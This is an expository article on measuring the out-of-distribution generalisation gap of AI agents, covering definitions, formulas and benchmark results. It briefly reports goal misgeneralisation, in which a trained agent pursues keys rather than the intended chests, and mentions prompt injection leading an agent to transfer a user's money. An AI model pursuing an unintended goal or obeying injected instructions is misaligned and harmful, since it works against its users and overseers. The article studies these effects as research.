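# The out-of-distribution generalisation gap as a measure of robustness in artificial agents

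## Agents, distributions and accuracy

The out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation gap of an artificial agent is the difference between its success rate under the conditions of its training and its success rate once those conditions change. Researchers use it as a measure of robustness, and the less the success rate falls, the more robust the agent appears. The idea comes from machine learning, where a system learns its behaviour from examples or from trial and error, and no designer can supply every case it will later meet. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) describes OOD generalisation as a fundamental challenge for reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error from rewards. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, evaluated 15 language models as agents on two benchmarks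 and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability, which they take to include stable performance under changed conditions.

### Agents and their success rates

In a task called DoorKey, a program moves about a room drawn as a grid of 8 by 8 squares. It has to find a key, unlock the door that blocks its way and get to the exit. It sees only a patch of 7 by 7 squares, and at each step it can move forward, turn, or do something with an object, such as picking it up. DoorKey belongs to MiniGrid, an open-source collection of small grid worlds that researchers use because the rooms take little computation to generate and are easy to vary.

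The grid-world program is an agent in the broad sense of a system that observes an environment and chooses actions over several steps to complete a task. The word has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition is based on language models that direct their own processes and use of tools. The broad sense covers both.

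An agent's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each available action, given what the agent has observed so far. An episode is one attempt at the task, from the starting position until the agent succeeds, fails or runs out of time. *BabyAI* (2018), which describes a language-learning platform built on MiniGrid, counts an episode as a success if the agent meets the task's criterion within a step limit, which is higher for larger worlds.

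A classifier, meaning a program that sorts inputs into categories, has an obvious score, which is the share of inputs it labels correctly. An agent has no such answer key for its single steps. Turning left and turning right may both lead to the key eventually, and one wasted step usually costs nothing. What a researcher can mark right or wrong is the whole episode. Write S = 1 for an episode that succeeds and S = 0 for one that fails; over N episodes the success rate is then

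success rate = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) / N

The success rate is a classifier's accuracy with episodes in place of inputs, so Rabanser and colleagues write it "Acc". Some other scores also depend on speed. Lassiter and Bent describe a navigation measure that multiplies each success by the ratio of the shortest path's length to the length of the path the agent took, and some MiniGrid tasks pay less reward the more actions the agent uses. The plain success rate is easier to interpret when comparing small and large rooms, because a slow success still counts as 1.

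Rabanser and colleagues point out that a mean success rate cannot distinguish an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails just as often but at random, or a formatting error from a deleted file.

Training produces an agent's policy, but people choose its architecture, which is the type of neural network it uses, the modules it contains and how they connect. Lassiter and Bent recount an older division of architectures into reactive ones, which apply condition-action rules directly to what the agent senses, deliberative ones, which reason over an internal symbolic representation of the world, and hybrids of the two. A language model alone only turns text into more text. To build an agent from one, developers add a scaffold, which is software that supplies tools (functions the model can call, such as a search or a calendar), a memory, and a loop in which the model acts, receives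 the result and acts again. Two agents that use the same model therefore have different architectures if their scaffolds differ.

### Distributions and held-out tests

The agent is meant to open doors in many different rooms, so its training rooms come from a generator, which takes a number and produces a room with its own walls, key and door. The generator defines a distribution, which is a range of possible rooms together with the probability of each. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call whatever determines the room, here the number, its context. The context stays constant within an episode and can change between episodes. When contexts are drawn independently from one distribution, every draw follows the same probabilities, and one room gives no information about the next.

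Suppose the agent trains on 200 such rooms. A high success rate in those rooms shows little, since the agent may have memorised 200 sequences of moves. Researchers therefore usually run a held-out test, measuring success in rooms that they kept out of training or generated afresh. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that randomly splitting a fixed dataset into training and test cases is enough, because both parts then follow the same distribution. The success rate on such new but similar cases is the agent's in-distribution (ID) accuracy. Reinforcement learning researchers adopted this practice late. Kirk and colleagues observe that much of the field's research tested agents in exactly the environment in which they had trained, and that the resulting policies often failed when the environment was slightly adjusted.

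A held-out test guards against memorising but little else. If every training room measured 8 by 8, so does every held-out room, and the test cannot show how the agent handles other sizes. Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, argues more generally that standard held-out evaluation will not reveal how a model copes with changes its developers did not foresee and build into the test.

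The researcher then tests the agent in rooms of 16 by 16 squares, which the training generator could not produce. This is an OOD test because the test distribution differs from the training distribution. Any such difference is called a distribution shift. The agent's success rate in the large rooms is its OOD accuracy, and the OOD gap is its ID accuracy minus its OOD accuracy. Kirk and colleagues require the test to be zero-shot, a condition shared by most work on the subject. This means the agent gets no further training in the large rooms, although a policy with a memory may still adjust to a room within a single episode.

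The OOD gap is distinct from overfitting. If an agent succeeds in 99% of its training rooms, 90% of new small rooms and 60% of large ones, the drop from 99% to 90% is due to overfitting to the particular rooms it trained on, and the drop from 90% to 60% is the OOD gap.

### What can shift

The standard vocabulary for distribution shift comes from classifiers. Suppose a classifier labels each square of the grid "key" or "no key". Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the right label for any given input does not. The squares might become darker or dustier, for example. Under label shift, the proportions of the labels change but squares with each label look the same as before. One square in fifty might hold a key, where one in ten did before. Under concept shift, the right label for a given input changes. If red keys stop opening anything and the label "key" now means "opens a door",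 an identical picture of a red key needs a different label.

These terms fit an agent only loosely, because an agent acts in an environment as well as receiving inputs. Kirk and colleagues sort the possible changes by which part of the environment varies, and they use driving as an example. A new city changes the situations in which the car starts, and fog changes its observations. An unfamiliar road surface changes the dynamics, meaning what happens after a given action, and a new destination changes the goal.

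Larger rooms are like the new city: the starting situations are new, but a key looks the same and turning left still turns the agent left. Repainting the walls would change the observations. Both changes come close to covariate shift. Making the floor slippery, so that "forward" sometimes moves the agent two squares, would change the dynamics of the grid world. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) studies shifts of this type in simulated physics, varying properties such as gravity and friction while keeping the reward rule fixed. Changed dynamics resemble concept shift in one respect, since the same observation may now require a different action. Label shift has no exact counterpart; the nearest is probably a change in how often each kind of task comes up.

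Benchmarks cover these changes unevenly. Of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 vary the starting states and 29 the observations, but only 20 vary the reward and 19 the dynamics. This is mostly because rearranging a simulated world or changing its appearance takes less work than changing its physics.

"Changed goals" can mean two things. A designer may set a new task, in which case the agent needs to be told about it. Or the reward rule may stay the same while a new environment reveals that the agent learned a different goal from the one intended. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in mazes that held keys and chests. Opening a chest used up one key, and only chests earned reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes reversed the ratio. In the test, the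 agent routinely gathered all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, although the surplus keys were worthless. Training had left it open whether keys were a means or an end, and the new ratio showed which of the two the agent had learned. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains the effect in a later version of the environment. With 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values keys for their own sake behaves much like one that values only chests, but with 10 keys and 3 chests, the agent that values keys makes long detours.

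Langosco and colleagues contrast this with a failure of capability, in which the agent does nothing sensible after the shift. A success rate does not distinguish the two failures, so an agent that blunders into walls can get the same score as one that skilfully pursues the wrong goal.

Language-model agents also face changes in their tools. Rabanser and colleagues reorder the fields in a tool's output, switch date formats or rename a function's parameters, without changing the correct solution. A person would hardly notice these semantics-preserving changes. The equivalent for the key-fetching agent would be swapping the buttons for "pick up" and "turn left" and telling the agent about the swap.

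### How errors compound

An agent's actions determine which states it encounters, so a mistake changes its later inputs, whereas a classifier's mistake has no effect on the next image it receives. One wrong turn early in a large room can take the agent to a corner unlike anything it saw in training, where its policy is less reliable and another wrong turn is more likely.

Longer episodes lower the success rate even without that feedback. Suppose every decision carries a 1% chance of a fatal error, independently of the others. The agent then succeeds in 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, of episodes that take 20 decisions, and in 0.99⁶⁰, about 55%, of those that take 60. If small rooms take 20 decisions and large rooms 60, the OOD gap is 27 points, even though the agent decides equally well in both. A second agent with half the error rate, 0.5% everywhere, would score about 90% and 74%, a gap of only 16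 points. Its gap would be smaller because it makes fewer errors in every room, not because it has any special ability to handle large ones. Real agents can often recover from errors, which weakens the effect, so these figures illustrate its direction but don't predict its size.

### Three senses of robustness

A claim about the OOD gap covers only part of what people mean by "robust", namely robustness to distribution shift, in which the world changes without anyone trying to make the agent fail. This robustness is always to some particular shift. Yu and colleagues remark that no model can generalise to a test distribution that bears no resemblance to its training distribution, and that a model is unlikely to handle all the solvable shifts at once.

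Good results in 16 by 16 rooms are no evidence that an agent can withstand deliberate attack, because a success rate averages over ordinary cases and an attacker searches for the worst one. In the grid world, an attacker could study a particular agent and paint a decoy that it mistakes for a key. For language-model agents, Lassiter and Bent describe prompt injection, in which an attacker gets the agent to carry out an unauthorised instruction, such as transferring $5,000 out of a user's bank account. Rabanser and colleagues leave attacks out of their measurements.

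A researcher can also leave the room unchanged and introduce noise inside the agent, for instance by adding random values to the memory that records whether it holds the key. Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, built small agents with and without certain modules and found that one design, in which a central workspace broadcasts its contents to the rest of the network, amplified such noise until the agent became extremely fragile. A second family of agents withstood the same disturbance. It does not follow from the definitions that agents sensitive to internal noise also have a large OOD gap, so experiments are needed to find out whether they do. Internal noise differs from what Rabanser and colleagues call a fault, such as a tool that times out or returns a garbled response, because a fault happens outside the agent and so counts as a change in its conditions.

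### The gap as an outcome

A developer might measure an agent's OOD gap only to decide whether to deploy it. A more ambitious use is to treat the gap as an experimental outcome and test whether the agent's design explains it. The researcher changes the architecture, keeps the training and the two tests the same, and looks for a change in the gap. Phua attempts something related using measurements taken on the agents, and reports that a composite of three of these measurements predicts OOD fragility.

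In *Sparsely Changing Latent States for Prediction and Planning in Partially Observable Domains*, Gumbsch, Butz and Martius (2021) ran an experiment of the first kind on the key-fetching agent. They trained two versions of the agent on DoorKey in 8 by 8 rooms, then tested both in 16 by 16 rooms without further training. One version used an LSTM for its memory, a standard recurrent network that updates its memory at every step. The other used their own design, GateL0RD, which can leave its memory unchanged and is penalised during training for each change it makes. The two versions did about equally well in the small rooms, but the GateL0RD version had a higher mean success rate in the large ones, and so a smaller generalisation gap. Gumbsch and colleagues think this is probably because an agent in a large room has to remember for longer that it has picked up the key.

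The explanation is plausible, and the equal scores in small rooms rule out the simplest alternative, that GateL0RD was just better at the task. But some of the difference at 16 by 16 could come from training settings that suited one memory module better than the other. The two agents had different memory modules but the same training settings, and on a different MiniGrid task, a lower learning rate (the size of the adjustments a network makes as it trains) was enough to bring the LSTM agent up to a 100% success rate.

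## How the gap is defined and calculated

The two DoorKey agents did about equally well in small rooms, so the one that did better in large rooms had the smaller gap under any reasonable formula. In most comparisons, the agents start from different accuracies, and the choice of formula can determine which one looks more robust. A researcher who measures starting accuracy in the training rooms, rather than in new rooms of the same size, can also mistake overfitting for sensitivity to the shift.

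### Three accuracies and two gaps

Besides its ID and OOD accuracy, an agent that trains on a fixed set of rooms has a training accuracy, which is its success rate in those same rooms. Two gaps lie between the three figures:

train-test gap = training accuracy − ID accuracy

OOD gap = ID accuracy − OOD accuracy

The agent described earlier, with accuracies of 99%, 90% and 60%, had an OOD gap of 30 points. Suppose a second agent scores 99%, 70% and 60%. Both agents lose 39 points in total, but 29 of the second agent's lost points are due to overfitting and only 10 are the OOD gap. Without a held-out test, the two would look equally sensitive to room size, and researchers would mistake a design that only reduced memorising for one that coped better with large rooms.

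Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019) argue in *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement learning research tends to mix two errors. They call these intrinsic error, which arises because a finite sample of episodes never represents its distribution perfectly, and external error, which arises because the distribution itself has changed. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes the same split for language models that learn from tasks with automatically checkable answers. In *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, the change in distribution adds a term to ordinary generalisation error that disappears when the training and test distributions are the same. The split matters in practice because the two errors have different remedies. For an agent trained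 in 8 by 8 rooms, more rooms of that size will usually reduce overfitting but may not help at all in 16 by 16 rooms.

Papers use the phrase "generalisation gap" for different quantities. Kirk and colleagues define it as training performance minus test performance, which can include overfitting, external error or both. In Procgen, a suite of video games with generated levels, the standard procedure is to train on 200 levels and test on the full distribution from which they came. The generator does not change, so the resulting gap is a train-test gap. *Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Regularization* (2020) attributes large gaps of this type to training sets too small to represent the whole distribution. Wang and colleagues class the gap in a similar experiment as mostly external error because the number of levels differed between training and testing. Under the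 definitions above, it is overfitting, because the training levels were a small sample from the test distribution.

Sometimes no held-out score is available, and training performance is used instead. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) reanalysed RL-ViGen, a benchmark that changes the visual input to simulated robots and cars. They estimated each method's starting score from its published learning curves by averaging performance over the last 10% of training. They call the resulting performance losses approximate, and these losses would also include any overfitting to the training scenes.

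### Estimating the gap from episodes

The expected accuracy of a policy π on a distribution D is the probability that an episode succeeds when its room comes from D:

Acc(π, D) = E[S]

Here S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, as before, and E is the average over all the rooms in D, weighted by their probabilities, and over any randomness in the agent or the room. If P is the training distribution and Q the shifted one, the OOD gap is Acc(π, P) − Acc(π, Q). Nobody can run every possible room, so a researcher draws n fresh rooms from each distribution and puts success rates in place of the expected values:

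estimated gap = (S₁ + … + Sₙ)/n on rooms from P − (S₁ + … + Sₙ)/n on rooms from Q

Wang and colleagues note that the error in an average score over n episodes shrinks roughly with 1/√n. When each episode scores 0 or 1, their bound limits the error to about 14 percentage points for 100 episodes and 4 for 1,000, with 95% confidence. Typical errors are smaller, but a gap combines the errors of two averages, and a comparison of two gaps combines the errors of four.

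The bound holds only for a policy that does not depend on the test episodes. Training accuracy breaks this condition because training selects a policy for its success in the training rooms. The OOD test can also break it when its results influence the choice of model. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* requires that choice to be independent of the OOD test cases. A researcher who saves twenty versions of an agent and reports the one that did best in large rooms will probably understate its gap.

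Many OOD tests contain several shifted versions of each task. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, gives formulas for averaging the successes over all versions and for counting a task only if the agent succeeds in every version. Yu and colleagues report that most benchmarks average over the test environments. The stricter rule is attractive where any failure is serious, but it can produce a gap even when the tasks have not shifted. For example, an agent that succeeds on each attempt with probability 0.8, whatever the task, will succeed in all of five attempts on about 33% (0.8⁵) of unchanged tasks. Comparing that 33% with its average accuracy of 80% gives a gap of 47 points. The ID test therefore needs the same number of runs and the same scoring rule as the OOD test.

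The size of the gap depends just as much on how success is measured. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) tested eight language models on scientific tasks that took many turns. Tampering with the data and statistical evidence lowered accuracy by between 34 and 53 points, depending on the model, but lowered a measure of progress through the task by less than 4 points, because the agents kept advancing even as they made more errors.

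Papers also differ over the sign of the gap. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026), a study of deductive reasoning in language models, subtracts OOD accuracy from ID accuracy, so a drop is positive, as it is here. Bansal and Grover (2023), in *Leaving Reality to Imagination*, subtract ID from OOD, so a drop is negative. Wang and colleagues take the absolute value, which makes an agent that improved by 8 points indistinguishable from one that got worse by 8. Improvements do occur. In Wibowo and colleagues' driving results, a method called SVEA scored 98 under the mildest change of weather, against a training reference of about 90. Perhaps the new weather made driving easier, or the training reference, which was read off a curve, was a little low.

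### Two agents and five answers

In a hypothetical test, each room has four exits, only one of which is correct, and the episode ends when the agent takes an exit. An agent that picks exits at random succeeds 25% of the time, whatever the size of the room. Agent A succeeds in 90% of small rooms and 78% of large ones. Agent B succeeds in 50% of small rooms and 40% of large ones. In the table, I is ID accuracy, O is OOD accuracy and c is the chance level, all expressed as fractions.

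| Measure | Formula | Agent A | Agent B | Looks more robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOD gap | I − O | 12 points | 10 points | B |
| Retention ratio | O / I | 0.87 | 0.80 | A |
| Error multiple | (1 − O) / (1 − I) | 2.2 | 1.2 | B |
| Chance-corrected ratio | (O − c) / (I − c) | 0.82 | 0.60 | A |
| Drop in log-odds | ln[I / (1 − I)] − ln[O / (1 − O)] | 0.93 | 0.41 | B |

Each formula has a different criterion for equal robustness. Under the OOD gap, two agents are equally robust if they lose the same number of successes per hundred episodes. Someone planning for extra failures needs this number, which is 12 for A and 10 for B.

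The retention ratio is the share of successes that remains after the change. Many papers instead report the relative loss, which is 1 minus the ratio, or 13% for A and 20% for B. Rabanser and colleagues cap the ratio at 1, so an agent that does better after the change gets the same score as one that does equally well. Lassiter and Bent repeat this formula in their compendium. The cap keeps the score between 0 and 1 but biases it downward. If an agent is unaffected by the change and two noisy tests give ratios of 1.05 and 0.95, their average is 1. After capping, the average is 0.975, and the agent appears to have got slightly worse.

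The error multiple compares failures instead of successes. A's failures more than double, from 10 to 22 per hundred, while B's rise by a fifth, from 50 to 60. This is the natural measure when every failure costs money to fix and the budget is based on the old failure rate.

The chance-corrected ratio is the share of the agent's advantage over guessing that remains out of distribution. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, show why an uncorrected ratio can mislead, using classifiers of tissue images rather than agents. With two classes and a chance level of 0.50, a drop in score from 0.60 to 0.50 and a drop from 0.95 to 0.792 are both relative losses of about 17%. However, the first classifier has lost all of its advantage over chance, while the second has lost 35%.

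Log-odds are the logarithm of the number of successes per failure. A goes from 9 successes per failure to about 3.5, and B from 1 to about 0.67. The scale has no upper or lower limit, so a rise from 98% to 99% counts about as much as a rise from 50% to 67%. Log-odds suit a shift that makes every task harder by a similar amount, if success depends on the difference between an agent's skill and a task's difficulty.

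No formula is neutral, because each rests on an assumption about what counts as an equal loss at a different starting accuracy. To count as exactly as robust as A, B would have to succeed in 38% of large-room episodes by the OOD gap, 43% by the retention ratio, 45% by the chance-corrected ratio and 28% by log-odds. By the error multiple, B would have to fail in 110% of episodes, which is impossible, so B counts as more robust whatever its result. B actually succeeds in 40%, which makes it more robust than A by the OOD gap, log-odds and the error multiple, but less robust by the retention and chance-corrected ratios.

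Knowing how the shift causes failures can narrow the choice of measure. In the earlier example of compounding errors, one agent made twice as many fatal mistakes per decision as the other, and their OOD gaps were 27 and 16 points. But their error multiples are about 2.5 and 2.7, and their drops in log-odds 1.3 and 1.2. Neither agent made worse decisions in large rooms, so these two measures, which are similar for both agents, describe the case better. If a fifth of the large rooms were instead impossible for either agent, however skilled, and the rest were no harder than before, each agent would keep 80% of its successes, and the retention ratio would be the measure that is equal for both.

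Absolute and relative gaps can also rank real agents differently. In one of the RL-ViGen tests that Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed, simulated robot hands had to work in front of a moving background. The success rate of a method called PIE-G fell from about 86% in training to 66% in the test, and that of another, SVEA, fell from about 51% to 34%. SVEA had the smaller drop in percentage points (17 against 20), but PIE-G lost a smaller share of its training success rate (23% against 33%).

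### Why the two accuracies belong beside the gap

None of the five formulas gives the agents' success rates in large rooms, which matter most in practice. A succeeds in 78% of large rooms and B in 40%, so A is the better choice for that setting.

Kirk and colleagues give a reason someone might still prefer the agent with the smaller gap. Research benchmarks often bear little resemblance to the tasks people eventually want agents to do, and performance can vary a great deal with the task and the training settings. In a new setting, the agent with the smaller gap may be more likely to perform about as well as its developer has seen it perform. This argument is reasonable where surprises have serious consequences and the predictable level of performance is acceptable, but it is much weaker for an agent that predictably fails half the time. Kirk and colleagues recommend judging agents mainly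 by their performance in specific settings and using the gap as a supplement, for instance to separate agents with very similar test scores.

Wibowo and colleagues report raw scores beside their percentages for a similar reason, because a method that loses a smaller share of its score can still score lower. Under the mildest change of weather in the driving simulator, the method DrQ lost 17% of its training score and PIE-G lost 37%, but DrQ scored 32 and PIE-G scored 57.

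A developer can also shrink the gap by making an agent worse. If agent A is changed so that it succeeds in only 78% of small rooms, and its performance in large rooms stays the same, its gap falls from 12 points to zero. Bansal and Grover warn that a classifier may close the gap while its individual accuracies fall. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) accordingly lists OOD accuracy and the ID-OOD gap as separate metrics. A reader can calculate every measure in the table from the two accuracies and the chance level, but cannot recover either accuracy from the gap alone.

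### Scores without a fixed scale

Success rates run from 0 to 1, but many environments give a return, the total reward an agent collects in an episode, which can take any value. This makes ratios unreliable. After a change of road layout, the return of a driving method called CURL fell from about 87 in training to −2.5, a relative loss of 103%. If the designers had added 10 points to every episode, the same driving would have given returns of 97 and 7.5, a loss of 92%. Subtracting the returns avoids this problem, but the gap then depends on the scale of the rewards, so multiplying all rewards by ten also multiplies the gap by ten. Kirk and colleagues add that when rewards are not comparable between training and test, the size of the gap may mean little, and it is useful only for comparing methods.

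A common remedy is to place each return between two reference points, measured separately for each distribution:

normalised score = (return − random agent's return) / (best achievable return − random agent's return)

The normalised gap is the normalised ID score minus the normalised OOD score. Suppose a random agent collects 20 points of reward in small rooms (ID) and 10 in large rooms (OOD), while the best possible agent collects 120 and 60. An agent whose return falls from 100 in small rooms to 45 in large rooms loses 55 points. Its normalised scores are 0.80 and 0.70, so the normalised gap is only 0.10. Most of the raw drop occurred because the large rooms had less reward to collect.

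The best achievable return is often unknown, so researchers have to use the return of the best agent they have. Even when it is known, normalising by it corrects for how much reward is available, but not for how easily an agent can collect it. *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026) measures how far a fine-tuned language model falls short of the best achievable result. In one set of tasks with transition probabilities lower than any in training, the shortfall was between zero and 7%. The paper cautions that these tasks may have been easier, because lower probabilities made changes of state less frequent.

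### Floors and ceilings

An agent that picks exits at random succeeds in 25% of small rooms and 25% of large ones. Its OOD gap is zero, its retention ratio and error multiple are both 1, and its log-odds do not change. By these four measures it is perfectly robust. Only the fifth, the chance-corrected ratio, shows a problem, because it becomes zero divided by zero. Kirk and colleagues also note that a random policy can have a gap of zero without performing well.

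Agents only a little better than chance have a milder form of the problem. B can lose 25 points before it is guessing, and A can lose 65, so a severe shift will tend to give A the larger gap whatever their designs. Grisi and colleagues report that one of their tissue classifiers began with an accuracy of 0.548 on images from unfamiliar hospitals, where guessing gives 0.50. As the training data became more misleading, its average relative loss was 1.2%, but 10.7% when measured against its small advantage over chance.

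Bansal and Grover trained image classifiers entirely on computer-generated pictures. The classifiers were only about 30% accurate on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, with small gaps between that and their accuracy on shifted versions of it. The photographs were unlike the training pictures, so the supposed ID score was itself an OOD score. The small gaps show that the classifiers did similarly badly on several kinds of unfamiliar picture. Effective robustness is one attempt to allow for different starting accuracies, by comparing a model's OOD accuracy with a trend across other models.

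Because a success rate cannot fall below zero, it can also hide the effect of a more severe shift. In the robot-hand tasks, changing the colours of the scene cut the success rate of the method VRL3 from about 90% to zero, and a harder version of the change left it at zero. Wibowo and colleagues rightly interpret the lack of further decline as persistent poor performance, not robustness.

A test may also be too easy to separate the agents. Rabanser and colleagues found this ceiling effect in most of their models when they introduced tool faults or changed the format of tools. High ID accuracy also makes the error multiple unstable. In *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning*, GPT-5.6 scored 96.4% on clean tasks and GPT-5.5 scored 94.8%. When the tasks contained an invalid premise, GPT-5.6 lost 31 points, more than GPT-5.5 did. That drop multiplied GPT-5.6's error rate by 9.7. The same drop from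 GPT-5.5's starting accuracy would have multiplied the error rate by only 7.0, although the two starting accuracies are less than 2 points apart. At an ID accuracy of 100%, the error multiple requires division by zero and the log-odds are infinite.

When success rates are close to the 100% ceiling, agents that score about the same can differ greatly in skill. Suppose one agent succeeds in 99% of small rooms and another in 99.9%. A test of 100 episodes will rarely distinguish them. If large rooms reduce both agents' log-odds of success by 4.6, the first agent's success rate drops to 50% and the second's to 91%. Their OOD gaps are 49 and 9 percentage points, and they differ only because the agents already differed in skill in the small rooms.

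## What makes a test out of distribution for an agent

The size of an OOD gap depends on the test as well as on the agent. The key-fetching agent would probably do about as well in rooms of 9 by 9 squares as in its 8 by 8 training rooms, but it would probably fail almost every time in rooms of 100 by 100. Both tests are out of distribution, so a reader who knows only that a test was OOD cannot tell whether a gap of 5 points is impressive.

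### A ladder of distance

Researchers have no common unit for measuring how far a test is from an agent's training, but most tests can be roughly ordered by how much they share with the training tasks.

| What is new in the test | What stays the same | Example in the grid world |
|---|---|---|
| Instances | The generator and its settings | Another 8 by 8 room |
| Parameters beyond the trained range | The task and the rules | A 16 by 16 room |
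| Combinations of known parts | Each part taken separately | A blue key in a small room, after training with red keys in small rooms and blue keys in large ones |
| Task types | The world and the available actions | Putting a ball beside a box, after training only on locked doors |
| The whole domain | The general form of the problem | Loading trucks in a warehouse |

Accuracy on new instances is ID accuracy, and accuracy on the other four kinds of test is OOD accuracy. The tests are ordered by what they share with training, which may not match how badly agents do on them. For example, an agent might well manage a new type of task in a familiar room but fail at its old task in a 100 by 100 room.

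*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) presents an early protocol for testing agents beyond the range they were trained on. It used six simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole on a moving cart and making a one-legged robot, Hopper, walk 20 metres. Each task had a default version with fixed physical parameters, a random version that drew new parameters for every episode from a range around the defaults, and an extreme version that drew them from either side of that range. For example, a pendulum that the agent must hold upright has a length of 1 in the default version, between 0.75 and 1.25 in the random version, and either 0.5 to 0.75 or 1.25 to 1.5 in the extreme version.

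Packer and colleagues trained agents on each version and tested them on all three, then summarised the nine success rates in three scores. The default score is the success rate of agents trained and tested on the default version. The interpolation score measures performance in conditions similar to those of training. It is the success rate of agents trained and tested on the random version, so it is the same as ID accuracy. The extrapolation score measures performance outside the training conditions. It is the geometric mean of the success rates of default-trained agents on the random version, default-trained agents on the extreme version, and random-trained agents on the extreme version.

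With PPO, a common training algorithm, and a simple network, the average scores over the six tasks were 78% for default, 71% for interpolation and 48% for extrapolation. The scores fell much more on Hopper, from 86% to 40% to 10%. The OOD gap of a random-trained agent is its success rate on the random version minus its success rate on the extreme one. This gap cannot be calculated from the summary scores by subtracting 48 from 71, because the extrapolation score also includes agents that trained only on the default version.

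In the extreme version, every parameter is outside its trained range at once, so a failure cannot be traced to any one of them. Driving tests that change several factors together have the same problem. Packer and colleagues also chose the ranges by hand so that a default-trained agent would struggle in the random version and fail in the extreme one. This is a sensible way to build a benchmark, since one that no agent fails would be useless, but it means that the drop in default-trained agents' performance is partly a result of the selection. The size of that drop is therefore weak evidence of how fragile such agents are in general.

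### States that training could not reach

An agent can also face new situations when the rules and parameters of its environment stay the same. Witty, Lee and colleagues showed this in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) using Amidar, a video game similar to Pac-Man. The player earns reward the first time it crosses each line segment of the board, and the episode ends when one of five enemies touches the player. Every game starts from the same position.

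Witty and colleagues divide the game's states into those an agent visits when it follows its own policy, those it could have reached by acting differently, and those it could not reach however it played. A fresh board with one segment already filled in is unreachable, although it is a valid position. The grid-world equivalent would be to place the agent on the exit side of a door that is still locked, since during training it could get there only by unlocking the door. This would make the task easier, and an agent that had learned to look for the exit would walk to it.

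The Amidar agent did badly on tests like this, even though nobody had searched for changes that would defeat it. With one segment filled in, it earned about a tenth of its usual reward, although the level was slightly closer to completion. With up to four segments filled in, or with a new starting position, it mostly stood still and often finished an episode without crossing a single segment.

The two groups of researchers use "interpolation" and "extrapolation" differently. Witty and colleagues define interpolation as performance in states that the agent could have reached but normally does not, and extrapolation as performance in states that it cannot reach. An agent can therefore fail to extrapolate in their sense even when every physical parameter keeps its training value.

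A change that looks small to a person may be large for an agent. Witty and colleagues compared activity in the last layer of an agent's network and found that the altered states in which it did worst were also the furthest from any it had met in training. This gives a numerical distance, but it is specific to one network, so two agents could be at different distances from the same test. The distance also depends on how the agent trained. Agents that began each training episode with 50 random actions, and so met a wider range of positions, earned almost twice as much reward in the altered games.

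### Withheld task types and new domains

For language-model agents, a common test of this kind is ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. It has six types of task: moving one object, moving two objects, examining an object under a lamp, and cleaning, heating or cooling an object before putting it away. The tasks in the official "unseen" test are new but belong to the same six types as the training tasks.

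In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) argue that this keeps the test close to training. They point out that Qwen 2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, scored 94.1% on it after ordinary fine-tuning (further training, here on recorded solutions), while a hand-written expert program scored 89.6%. The high score alone is weak evidence, because a model that generalised very well would also score highly on a distant test. The test's make-up is better evidence. Whatever it is called, the test consists of new instances of familiar task types, so it sits near the bottom of the ladder.

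Two recent experiments withheld whole task types instead. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train the model Qwen3-4B on four of the types, withholding cooling tasks and tasks that involve moving two objects. Its success rate averaged 83% on new tasks of the trained types and 47% on the withheld types (58% on cooling tasks and 36% on two-object tasks), so the OOD gap is 36 percentage points.

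When Ferraz and colleagues divided the task types into an easy group and a hard group and fine-tuned four models on only the easy group, the drops were larger.

| Model | Easy tasks (trained types) | Hard tasks (withheld types) | OOD gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3-8B | 98.6% | 34.4% | 64.2 points |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 86.3% | 21.3% | 65.0 points |
| Qwen 2.5-7B-1M | 98.6% | 23.0% | 75.6 points |
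| Gemma 3-4B | 61.6% | 1.6% | 60.0 points |

In another version of the experiment, the agent received two recorded attempts at similar tasks before it started each task, both in fine-tuning and in the test. Ministral's success rate on the hard tasks rose to 88.5%, and its gap shrank to about 9 points. But the records it received in the test came from the hard task types, so although this version is still zero-shot, it no longer withholds those types completely. Much of the improvement may come from the test being closer to what the agent has seen.

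The largest shift is to a new domain. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 1.7 billion parameters to write plans in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. Each PDDL domain has its own objects and actions, such as ferries that carry cars or robots that paint floor tiles. The training data came from 40,000 solved problems in ten domains. A checking program accepted 82.9% of the model's plans for 1,000 new problems from the same ten domains, which means that every action was allowed and the plan reached its goal. The program accepted none of the model's plans for 500 problems from two other domains, Rover and Briefcase.

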